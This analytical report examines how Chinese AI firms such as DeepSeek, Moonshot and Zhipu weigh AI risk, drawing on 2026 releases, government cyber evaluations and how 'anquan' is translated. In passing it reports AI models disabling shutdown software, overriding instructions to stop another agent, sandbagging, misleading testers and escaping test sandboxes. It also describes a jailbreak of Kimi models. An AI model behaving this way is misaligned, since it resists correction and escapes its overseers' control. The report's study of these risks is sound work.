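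Success has probably made DeepSeek more cautious about discussing risk. In April 2025 China's top leaders held a study session on AI, and *AI Safety in China #20*, a newsletter, suggests that DeepSeek's success may have increased their interest. The leaders wanted AI to serve industry, reduce dependence on foreign technology and be "safe, reliable, and controllable". If the country's most celebrated AI company said its models might become uncontrollable, it would cast doubt on whether AI can meet that last aim and perhaps slow its use in industry.

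We can only guess what consequences such an announcement would have for DeepSeek. The Chinese government is optimistic about AI but tolerates some worry. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that China has begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risk even as it relies on AI for economic growth, and Chen was able to express pessimism at a conference that the government organised. But the state can also overrule an AI company on important matters. Chinese regulators ordered Meta to give up its purchase of Manus, a Chinese start-up, and former investors bought the company back in August 2026, according to Semafor's *China’s AI ecosystem gears up to challenge US* (2026). That dispute was about ownership, but executives at other companies could reasonably conclude that the state might overrule them on other matters too.

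In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, so they are weaker evidence than a published rule or the order about Manus. If the reports are accurate, they help explain why American developers rarely meet DeepSeek's staff. They are not evidence of DeepSeek's view of risk, because the limits would apply to researchers whatever their views. They also do not explain why DeepSeek writes so little about risk, since its staff can publish from Hangzhou, where the company is based.

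### Whether politics explains the silence

The China Media Project argues that the Party's goals for AI as a source of national strength seriously constrain Chinese companies and scientists. Its argument about what Chinese safety tests measure is persuasive. Ten of the seventeen companies that signed the AIIA commitments contributed to the CAC's standards. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT also notes that Chinese evaluations focus on compliance with domestic laws and values, while foreign ones tend to emphasise frontier risks.

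Chinese researchers have published on severe risks despite political constraints. AI Frontiers reports that in 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published its safety framework along with tests of Chinese and foreign models, which used software from the British government's AI safety institute. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a later report in the same line of work, studies deception, manipulation and agents whose behaviour gets worse as they learn. It finds that reminding such agents to be safe gives only superficial protection.

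Chinese researchers also test DeepSeek's models without its help. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the results. When Fangcun warned the model that a shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. In another test the model stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions to leave that program alone. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. DeepSeek did not immediately comment.

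Loss of control is not a forbidden subject in China, since a state laboratory can publish on it and an independent group in Beijing can criticise a famous company by name. Politics may still make it harder for a private company to call its own product dangerous, but so may investors and customers in any country. The China Media Project accepts that Chinese companies have internal safety benchmarks. Its argument better explains why DeepSeek might withhold a worrying result than why it would have no worries.

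### Three explanations

DeepSeek may simply not be very concerned about severe harm. The R1 report fits this explanation, since it describes detailed tests for offensive and illegal content but gives no sign that DeepSeek measured whether R1 could help someone make a pathogen. If DeepSeek is unconcerned, its internal files should show few tests of dangerous capabilities before each release, and bad results should rarely delay a launch.

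DeepSeek may also be worried but keep this private. In *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one writer passes on an anonymous claim that DeepSeek tests for dangerous capabilities before each release and doesn't tell outsiders. The writer puts the chance that DeepSeek runs state-of-the-art tests of this kind below one in five. DeepSeek could still run simpler tests, but a second-hand anonymous claim is poor evidence even for those. DeepSeek has said that it regularly tests its systems and updates its safeguards, according to a Reuters review in The Straits Times' *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme*, but this could refer to the content tests that the regulator requires.

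Fangcun's results offer a little support for the idea that DeepSeek is privately concerned about risk. V4.1 Flash did better than earlier V4 models in scenarios involving blackmail, dangerous tools and explicit permission to shut the model down. Somebody at DeepSeek may have worked on those behaviours deliberately, or the model may just have become better at following instructions, which would also explain why it nearly always allowed a shutdown when told to.

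Private concern about AI risk would be harder to detect at DeepSeek than at an American company. Reuters points out that Chinese AI companies have not faced the public warnings from employees and executives that American ones have, so the absence of dissent at DeepSeek doesn't show that everyone there is comfortable. Better evidence of DeepSeek's view would be a dated test report shared with a regulator or a trusted outsider, or a delayed release that a shortage of chips could not explain.

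The remaining possibility is that DeepSeek is a small firm that publishes research and little else. This best fits the form of its statements. It discussed misuse in a journal article and cheating agents in an engineering paper, and it went almost a year without a public appearance. Its silence about catastrophe is therefore weaker evidence of its views than the same silence would be from a company whose chief executive gives weekly interviews. The claim that it is small is less convincing, since its paper about sandboxes lists more than 130 names.

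This explanation would be less plausible if DeepSeek began to comment freely on chips, regulation and jobs while still avoiding severe risk, and more plausible if it published tests of its models' skill at cyberattacks or biology once those became interesting research problems. Even if the explanation is right, it accounts only for how DeepSeek communicates, since a research firm that says little in public could be very worried about risk or hardly worried at all.

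For now, American developers have good reason to believe that DeepSeek takes ordinary misuse and cheating agents seriously, but they should hardly change their view of how it sees catastrophic risk. DeepSeek could give them more evidence, without revealing anything dangerous, by stating which capabilities it tested before a release and when.

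## Two Chinese releases in summer 2026: Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Each company first offered its model through its own service and promised to publish the weights soon afterwards. Moonshot gave no sign that it considered publishing the weights dangerous. Zhipu said it would use the wait to test GLM-5.3 and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

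| | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 16 July | 14 August |
| Weights promised for | 27 July | About two weeks after launch |
| Weights public | 27 July | By early September |
| Reason given for the wait | None on its countdown page | Hacking ability |
| Testers during the wait | US and UK government institutes | Zhipu and selected security partners |
| Results of that testing | Public four days before the weights | None in the model card |

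Moonshot waited eleven days and Zhipu about fourteen, so the release with a safety delay and the one without differed by about three days. That gap is weak evidence of whether the two companies hold different beliefs about risk. Better evidence would have to come from what they said and did during the wait.

### Moonshot and Kimi K3

Moonshot counted down to the release on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. On the countdown page, it promised a new architecture, tool use, and open weights, and did not mention risk (Hugging Face, *Kimi-K3*, 2026). Moonshot published the weights on the promised day (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026).

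Moonshot AI wrote in its model card, *Kimi K3*, that it aimed to make "frontier intelligence openly available for research, deployment, and further innovation". Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that the company also hoped to promote research on AGI. The card gives scores on 45 benchmarks, none devoted to misuse.

Moonshot had nonetheless noticed how its American rivals handle dangerous requests. Its in-house coding test includes some cybersecurity tasks, and Moonshot recorded how often American models declined to do them. Out of 80 tasks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused one and fell back to a more restricted mode on 13. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused ten, while the older GPT-5.5 refused three. A Chinese developer could infer from this that OpenAI had tightened its limits on cyber work, but not whether it had done so out of concern.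 Moonshot must also have known that its rivals saw a problem here.

Moonshot said more about its safeguards only when journalists asked. Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică*, a Romanian report based on BBC journalism, describes how Mindgard, a security-testing company, got two Kimi models to discuss subjects that their safeguards should have blocked. Mindgard did not establish whether the answers would work in practice. It emailed Moonshot on 27 July, the day the weights came out, and again about a week later, but says it heard back only after the BBC contacted Moonshot. Moonshot replied that in its internal evaluations the model had generally refused such requests at a high rate. So Moonshot does test refusals, though it left those tests out of the model card. The slow reply could mean that Moonshot didn't care much about the problem, or that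 nobody had read the emails.

### Zhipu's two-week wait

Zhipu made GLM-5.3 by giving its previous model, GLM-5.2, more post-training. In this stage, a developer trains a finished base model on particular tasks. Zhipu writes in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up post-training. This is one of the few public statements in which a Chinese developer says its own model surprised it in a dangerous field.

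Zhipu calls GLM-5.3's ability to exploit vulnerabilities "emergent", which makes it sound more accidental than it was. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Zhipu deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Zhipu had not intended the model to improve so much at exploiting the flaws it found. A developer that trains a model to find flaws in order to help defenders may end up with one that can also attack.

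Zhipu planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights two weeks after launch, "following additional safety evaluation", according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). Selected security partners would get access in controlled environments. Axios reports that Zhipu also acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the weights once they were public.

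By early September the weights were on Hugging Face. The model card includes Zhipu's benchmark scores for hacking but doesn't name the partners, describe what they tested, or list any changes Zhipu made as a result. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the evaluation reassured Zhipu, led it to alter the model, or had no effect on the decision.

The joint US-UK test of Kimi K3 came out while Moonshot was waiting to release the model's weights. As a result, outsiders learned more about K3 before its weights were public than they learned about GLM-5.3 from the evaluation for which Zhipu had delayed its release.

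### Concern, publicity or pressure

Zhipu had good reason to be concerned. It measured a rise from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4% for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. It also made sense to wait before publishing the weights, the only step Zhipu could not undo.

However, Zhipu announced a release date before it had the evaluation results. An evaluation can inform a decision only if a bad result would change that decision, and Zhipu did not say what result would have made it wait longer or keep the weights private. DeepLearning.AI reports that Zhipu also published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, while the main model's weights were still pending. The smaller model may well be less dangerous, but Zhipu would have needed to test that too.

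Delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights probably cost Zhipu little. DeepLearning.AI lists the model as available during the wait through subscriptions starting at $18 a month, which suggests that the restricted access Axios describes applied only to the security partners' programme. Until the weights came out, no other company could host the model and undercut Zhipu's price. The delay is therefore weaker evidence of concern about risk than one that sacrificed revenue would be.

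Zhipu also got publicity out of the warning. On the day it announced the delay, it launched a programme to scan open-source software for bugs and a website claiming that GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws. It said that an open world needs "an open shield". A warning that a model is unusually good at hacking also makes it more attractive to security companies. But publicity can't fully explain the delay, because Zhipu could have advertised the same scores while publishing the weights immediately.

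Pressure from the Chinese government is harder to assess. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that the Ministry of Commerce had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. It doesn't list Moonshot among the companies called in, which would fit Moonshot's decision to release without any safety delay. Chinese scholars were also proposing a tiered system in which frontier models would undergo a security assessment before open release. Zhipu may have wanted to show that it could manage such an assessment itself.

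But on 13 August, the day before Zhipu's announcement, Cheung and Wang described tiered regulation as still under discussion, not law. Local officials had also welcomed Moonshot's plans. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* publicised K3 and repeated the promise to publish its weights. At the meetings with companies, officials raised the leakage and theft of AI technology, which is a different concern from criminal use. If regulators did cause the delay, the delay would be evidence of what the government wanted to protect, but only indirect evidence of what Zhipu thought about hacking.

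Zhipu may also have been thinking about the US government. Axios reported that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models. A visible delay for safety reasons could help Zhipu argue that Chinese companies release such models responsibly.

Zhipu could have had all of these motives. Its statement that GLM-5.3 improved faster than expected is better evidence of how it judged the risk than the delay is, because Zhipu named a harm and described what it had observed. The statement suggests that Zhipu took cyber misuse seriously enough to discuss it publicly, but doesn't show how likely Zhipu thought serious harm was. Zhipu also didn't mention loss of control or biological weapons in the statement.

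### What American developers could conclude at the time

American developers' public reactions were mostly about the models' abilities. On 20 July, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, summarised British evidence that open models were catching up with closed ones at hacking, under the subheading "The cyber-eschaton cometh". On 17 August, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, linked to Zhipu's launch page and warned that open models with near-frontier cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". DeepLearning.AI points out that his warning came only weeks after OpenAI's own agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems.

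Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, said he was surprised that Beijing still allowed a model as capable as K3 to have open weights. His remark treats the release mainly as the government's decision, which may be partly right but leaves out Moonshot's own judgment. An American developer that assumes Beijing decides everything will learn nothing about Moonshot from the company's conduct.

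On 27 July, an American developer could reasonably have concluded that Moonshot did not think K3 was too dangerous to release, but could not have known whether Moonshot had examined the danger and judged it small or had barely looked. K3's results would have supported judging the danger small, since the model was much worse at hacking than the best American models.

On 14 August an American developer could have raised its estimate that Zhipu worried about cyber misuse. But it should not have inferred that Zhipu worried more than Moonshot about AI risk in general. GLM-5.3 was better at hacking than K3, and the same company might have stayed silent about a model like K3 but warned about one like GLM-5.3. To compare the companies fairly, the developer would have needed to know what Moonshot would have done with GLM-5.3's test results.

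### What the outside tests measured

Three government assessments describe these models' hacking abilities more fully. The first, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), came out on 8 July. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so it didn't need access to Zhipu's service. It judged GLM-5.2 to be about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February.

CAISI also tested which requests GLM-5.2 would refuse. The model turned down most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI used a publicly known jailbreak. But when CAISI asked it to develop attacks step by step, without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused in ten tasks. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did and less often than other Chinese models. Zhipu had reported no results on cyber capability or safeguards for GLM-5.2. Two months later it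 published three cyber benchmarks for GLM-5.3, which could reflect a new concern about hacking or just better scores to report.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI then tested K3 together, and described two main tests in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of them, ExploitBench, gave K3 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and scored how far it got towards an attack. K3 scored 32% but never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

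In the second test, K3 tried to break into a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

One success in ten is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also had no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alarms. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The institutes tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, so a member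 of the public would get less help from them than the scores suggest.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimates how many months open-weight models lag behind the best closed models. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February, a lag of four months. On simulated networks, GLM-5.2 matched a model from November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

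A shorter time lag does not necessarily mean a smaller difference in ability. The estimate shows which older closed model GLM-5.2 matched. In April 2026, the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether open models would make similar jumps.

GLM-5.3's scores give an early indication that they might. The table compares Zhipu's ExploitBench figures with those of the government testers.

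| Model | Zhipu's figure | Government figure |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 21.4% (CAISI), 24% (joint test) |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 40.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | 57.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.0% | – |

Zhipu and CAISI ran ExploitBench differently. If CAISI's version lowered GLM-5.3's score by the same proportion as GLM-5.2's, GLM-5.3 would score about 48%, still above GPT-5.5 and not far below Mythos Preview. By this rough measure, an open model had reproduced much of April's jump in about four months. Zhipu's alarm in August was therefore plausible, although the 54.4% score is Zhipu's own figure and ExploitBench covers only one kind of software.

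AISI says the lag gives defenders time to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Zhipu's two weeks would add about 7 to 12% to a lag of four to seven months. The extra time could help if Zhipu's partners used it to find and fix flaws. Using it to strengthen the model's refusals would help less, because people who have the weights can often undo that training.

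### From weak safeguards to a developer's beliefs

These tests show what an attacker could do with the models, but the scores would be the same whether Moonshot and Zhipu had judged the danger small, thought the benefits to defenders outweighed it, or never measured it.

Low scores are just as ambiguous. K3's failure to reach the most serious stage of an attack could reflect restraint by Moonshot. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests another explanation, distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. If distillation is the reason, the result does not reflect a decision by Moonshot to make K3 safer.

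Weak safeguards could come from low concern, which would fit Moonshot's long silence towards Mindgard, or from a lack of money, staff or computing power. According to CAISI, Zhipu's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million. *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks* (Uren, 2026) cites two journalists who toured Chinese laboratories that May and heard nearly every researcher complain about a shortage of computing power. A company in that position may put what it has into making the model more capable. Even then, the choice reflects its priorities, because testing refusals costs far less than training a frontier model.

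A third possibility is that the developer has a different view of open weights. If anyone with the weights can remove a safeguard, a developer may see little point in building a strong one. It may also think restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, American models declined to help, so it used GLM-5.2. Zhipu could take this as evidence that a less restricted model makes the internet safer.

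Cheung and Wang's interview with a senior engineer at Zhipu is a rare record of such a view. On 17 July, four weeks before the company's warning, the engineer argued that publishing the weights of China's best models changes little. The engineer's reasons were that most people lack the computing power to run the models on a scale that would threaten China's national security, and that the United States has enough computing power but already has stronger models.

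The argument is reasonable, but it covers only threats to the Chinese state. A criminal attacking a hospital needs much less computing power and can rent it. AISI estimated that one long attempt to attack its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. The engineer may have held a different view of smaller attacks, or Zhipu's leaders may have disagreed with the engineer. Either way, the interview is better evidence of one employee's reasoning than of the company's risk judgment.

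Zhipu also has commercial reasons for open weights. Its director of product, Li Zixuan, said DeepSeek's success showed Zhipu it could become famous by publishing its models and still earn money from them. He added that Americans would not trust a Chinese company's paid service, so Zhipu had to be open to enter the American market. An American developer that reads every open release as a sign of low concern about AI risk would miss these reasons.

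The comparison of safeguards has another weakness. CAISI tested the American models with the filters that ordinary users encounter, but it tested GLM-5.2 from the downloaded weights, without any filters that Zhipu adds to its own service. This is a fair way to measure the danger, since an attacker can download the weights too, but a poor way to measure how much effort Zhipu puts into safety. DeepSeek's R1, for example, looked far safer with the company's filter than without it.

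### Moonshot's change in October

On 24 October Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had deliberately made the model worse at hacking. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, which carries a Reuters report, says the company removed cyber-related material from the model's training while trying to preserve general coding skills. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* adds that Moonshot had found this material in both the text and the practice tasks it used for training.

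Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with a similar version trained without these precautions. On the company's internal hacking test, the unrestricted version scored 90.5% and K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, so K3.1 Pro failed twice as often. Nobody outside the company has verified these figures. Even with the precautions, K3.1 Pro was better at hacking than its predecessor.

Removing the material is stronger evidence of concern than Zhipu's wait, because Moonshot gave up some of the model's ability and had to train a comparison version to measure the effect. The removal should also last longer than a refusal, since an attacker would have to teach the model the missing skills. Someone with the weights and enough computing power could probably do that.

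Moonshot also stated something close to a threshold. According to The Indian Express, it aims to avoid publishing weights that would advance "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is more specific than anything in the AIIA commitments, which Moonshot hadn't signed. But the limit depends on what other models can do and sets no fixed level of danger. If "absolute frontier" includes closed models, Moonshot can publish increasingly dangerous weights as long as American developers stay ahead. The limit also doesn't account for the ability of closed-model developers to monitor users and withdraw access, a difference from open weights that matters to AISI.

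An American developer that had judged Moonshot by its silence in July would have been surprised in October. The company may have become more worried after the government tests of K3 and Zhipu's warning about GLM-5.3. It may also have been responding to American threats of sanctions against Chinese developers, or to regulators in China, which had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools the week before. Or perhaps Moonshot was already concerned in July but had not yet found a way to reduce the risk. Records of when it began filtering the training data would help separate these explanations. If the filtering began before the Chinese proposal, for example, the proposal could not have prompted it.

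## One Chinese word for safety and security

When Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking, an English speaker could have called the change a safety measure or a security measure. In English, "safety" usually means protection from accidents and "security" means protection from attackers. Chinese has one word for both, *anquan* (安全). If a Chinese developer says it takes AI *anquan* seriously, an American rival can't tell from the word alone which dangers the developer has in mind.

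### What *anquan* covers

Chinese writers often make *anquan* more specific by putting another term in front of it.

| Meaning | Chinese phrase | Example of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Accident prevention | 具身智能安全 (safety of robots and other AI with a body) | A robot misjudges a distance and injures someone |
| Cybersecurity | 网络安全 | A criminal breaks into a company's network |
| Content control | 内容安全 | A chatbot discusses a banned political subject |
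| National security | 国家安全 | A foreign state obtains official secrets |

The phrase "AI *anquan*" (人工智能安全) can mean any of these. In September 2026 two senior Chinese officials emphasised different dangers of AI. Wang Lihong, of the internet regulator (the CAC), called for vigilance about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote an article listing six risks, which the Hong Kong news site HK01 summarises in *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*. None of the six was AI escaping human control. The first was that hostile forces would use deepfakes and AI-written text to spread political rumours, and the others were cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, foreign monopolies on technology, strain on social governance and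 changes in warfare.

Content control is the meaning American developers are most likely to miss. The state think tank CAICT and the Chinese company Ant Group tested DeepSeek's R1 and found that 6% of its reasoning touched on sensitive categories. ChinAI translates their term for this as a "new type of content security risk". An American developer might not consider it a safety or security problem.

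Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who writes ChinAI, translates *anquan* as "safety/security". This is awkward to read, but it shows readers that the Chinese word is ambiguous. Most translators pick one word, but not always the same one. Every September since 2024, a Chinese standards committee called TC260 has published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists AI risks and ways to reduce them. The committee translates *anquan* as "Safety" in the framework's title but as "security" in its own name, which contains the word "Cybersecurity".

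The state media have been no more consistent. The news agency Xinhua called the first version a "security governance framework" in *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024), and China Daily (2024) also wrote about "artificial intelligence security". A year later, Xinhua switched to "safety" in *China to unveil new version of AI safety governance framework* (2025). The Chinese title was the same in both years. An American who read only the English headlines might have concluded that China had become more worried about accidents.

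The research institutions that revised the AIIA commitments in July 2025 used both "safety" and "security" rather than choosing between them. ITHome's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) reproduces the bilingual text, in which the single *anquan* in the Chinese title becomes "Security and Safety" in English.

Chinese readers have the opposite problem, because the English distinction between "safety" and "security" disappears in Chinese. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, but the natural Chinese translation of both names is 人工智能安全研究所. Yaqi Li's China Focus essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) argues that in American policy "safety" implies a danger that countries share, while "security" implies an advantage over competitors. If Li is right, a Chinese developer that relies on translation could miss a political change that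 English readers would notice.

### Three phrases in translation

The official English version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) generally translates *anquan* as "safety" in its headings. Three phrases from the Chinese text show how much that choice affects the meaning.

TC260 wants China to 严守安全底线, or "hold firmly to the bottom line of *anquan*". This sounds like a promise to keep dangerous products off the market if *anquan* is translated as "safety", and a promise to protect the state if it is translated as "security". The rest of the sentence covers both, mentioning the public's legal rights, the public interest, national security and human survival. The day after the framework came out, the Foreign Ministry used "security" for a similar phrase in an English statement that also said AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable" (PTI, *China Backs Global AI Governance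 Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks*, 2026).

The committee also warns that attackers can 引导模型绕过安全护栏输出违法信息, which means "lead a model around its *anquan* guardrails to output illegal information". "Safety guardrails" would make an American developer think of a model refusing to help with a pathogen, while "security guardrails" would suggest defences against intruders. In China, "illegal information" includes political material that would be lawful in the United States, so the guardrails also enforce political rules, which neither translation makes obvious.

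The third phrase is 供应链安全风险, "supply chain *anquan* risk", which TC260 lists among what its English headings call "inherent safety risks of AI". "Supply chain safety" suggests faulty chips. "Supply chain security" is closer to the meaning, because the passage accuses unnamed countries of using export controls to cut off chips and software. The South Korean commentary *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (OhmyNews, 2026) calls this the most notable clause in the document. It concludes that Americans worry about AI escaping human beings, while China worries about AI escaping the order of the state and society. That contrast is too simple, since TC260 also says that AI must always remain under human control.

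An American reader shouldn't put much weight on any single English word in the framework. The same Chinese term, 衍生, appears as "secondary" in one of TC260's English headings and "derivative" in another.

### "Alignment" and "loss of control" in Chinese

American developers use "alignment" to mean making a model pursue the goals its developers intend. The usual Chinese translation is 对齐 (*duiqi*), and Framework 3.0 sometimes uses the word much as Americans do. TC260 writes that a model trained with too little "safety alignment" (安全对齐) can't properly internalise safety rules. But it also writes that false or biased training data can affect a model's "value alignment" (价值观对齐), making its answers less accurate and less trustworthy, or even illegal. A Chinese reader who knows "value alignment" from the second passage could think an American paper on the subject is about keeping a chatbot's answers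 correct and lawful.

TC260 uses "behaviour deviates from expectations" (行为偏离预期), not *duiqi* ("alignment"), for some of the behaviour that American researchers would call misalignment. It warns under this label that models may deceive their testers, hide their abilities, refuse users' instructions and acquire computer permissions without authorisation. An American who searched the Chinese text for *duiqi* would find the passages about safety rules and illegal answers but could miss the one about deception.

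Other Chinese authors use "value alignment" more like Americans do. According to ChinAI, a CAICT report lists "value alignment lapses" (价值对齐失效) among the unknown risks that come from rapidly improving models. So a translator can't apply one rule to every Chinese document.

"Loss of control" has a similar problem. The Chinese term, 失控 (*shikong*), can also describe a car whose brakes have failed. TC260 uses it for both misbehaving AI agents and a single malfunctioning warehouse robot. The Standard reports that a Chinese policy from May 2026 lists "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and requires developers to get better at blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. The newspaper Zaobao used *shikong* in its headline about DeepSeek's sandboxes, where the immediate danger was damage to the company's own systems. A Chinese company that says it guards against *shikong* may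 therefore mean only that it can stop an agent from deleting files.

The English version of Framework 2.0 uses the phrase in yet another way, warning of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The danger in that passage is that terrorists will learn how to make the weapons, which could happen even if the AI system does exactly what its user asks.

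### The framework from 2024 to 2026

TC260 has expanded its framework each year. It wrote the first version, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), to carry out the Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to its introduction. The table compares how the three versions cover the subjects that matter most for severe risk.

| | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
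|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI might become self-aware and escape human control | AI might copy itself and compete with humanity for control | Some models have already resisted shutdown and misled testers |
| Weapons misuse | Criminals might get nuclear or biochemical weapons knowledge | Terrorists might use AI to design and make such weapons | Attackers might build and spread autonomous cyber weapons |
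| Open models | Little or no discussion | Defects spread, and criminals can train malicious models | Users can remove safeguards, and developers can't repair every copy |

The first version of the framework described loss of control as a remote and extreme possibility, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The second version was more specific. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes its warning that nobody can rule out sudden leaps in intelligence, after which AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. TC260 recommended leaving final decisions to humans and installing circuit breakers for extreme situations.

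By the third version, TC260 could describe actual incidents as well as possible ones. It cites industry reports that models have disabled shutdown scripts and deliberately done worse on tests, and that some have broken out of isolated test environments into real systems to raise their scores. TC260 names no models, but the last case closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Chinese experts therefore seem to have learned about loss of control partly from what American developers disclosed. In the preface, TC260 adds that AI is showing early signs of improving itself, and that people should watch whether its development is moving faster than they can foresee and control.

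Sheehan and Singer think version 2.0 contains perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that AI training inevitably takes in knowledge with military uses. It recommended removing sensitive material about weapons from training data, and Moonshot later did something similar with material about hacking. Version 3.0 puts much more emphasis on cyberattacks and warns that an agent with a legitimate task may decide on its own to attack another system. OhmyNews reports that 3.0 also includes all the catastrophic risks that concern Americans, presumably including biological weapons.

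Sheehan and Singer consider version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights, though they find its remedy unsatisfying. TC260 called only for closer assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others. In version 3.0, it acknowledges that users can remove an open model's safeguards, but in the same paragraph it criticises closed models, saying that their developers set the rules alone and that outsiders can hardly audit them. Zhipu or Moonshot could cite that paragraph to justify either delaying the release of a model's weights or publishing them.

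None of the three versions is binding. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng describes 3.0 as a benchmark that regulators may follow. It is also hard to tell how much each risk matters to the authorities. Version 2.0 lists nearly thirty, and Sheehan and Singer note that political content has been the main concern behind China's binding AI rules. They still think the framework reflects real Chinese thinking, because TC260 seems to write it mainly for a domestic audience. TC260 released 2.0 during a national cybersecurity week instead of waiting for the United Nations meetings a week later. It released 3.0 at the same annual event, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

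### What a committee text reveals about a company

Sheehan and Singer report that the acknowledgments in version 2.0 include Alibaba and Huawei along with universities, research laboratories and technical organisations close to the government. Xinhua names two drafting bodies for version 3.0, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a technical centre of the CAC, and says companies also took part. OhmyNews puts the total at 26 research institutes, universities and companies.

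Another TC260 document, *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), a draft guide to using AI safely, gives a better idea of who sits on such committees. It lists 22 drafting organisations. Six are technology companies: Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi, Ant, Kuaishou and ByteDance's Volcano Engine. Two are banks, and most of the rest are state institutes. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu are not among the 22, although the list ends with "and others". The guide also names about fifty individual drafters, but not their employers.

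Taking part is weak evidence that a company is worried about AI risk. A company that sees little danger would still want to know what the regulator is planning and to argue against expensive requirements. The wording is not much better as evidence, because members who disagree can all accept a call for "attention and vigilance". 3.0's criticism of closed models would suit companies that publish their weights, but a state researcher could just as easily have written it.

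The acknowledgments show that Alibaba helped to draft a text that discusses AI competing with humanity for control, so somebody at the company has presumably encountered the idea. This makes unfamiliarity a less likely explanation for silence, though that person may have no influence over what the company releases.

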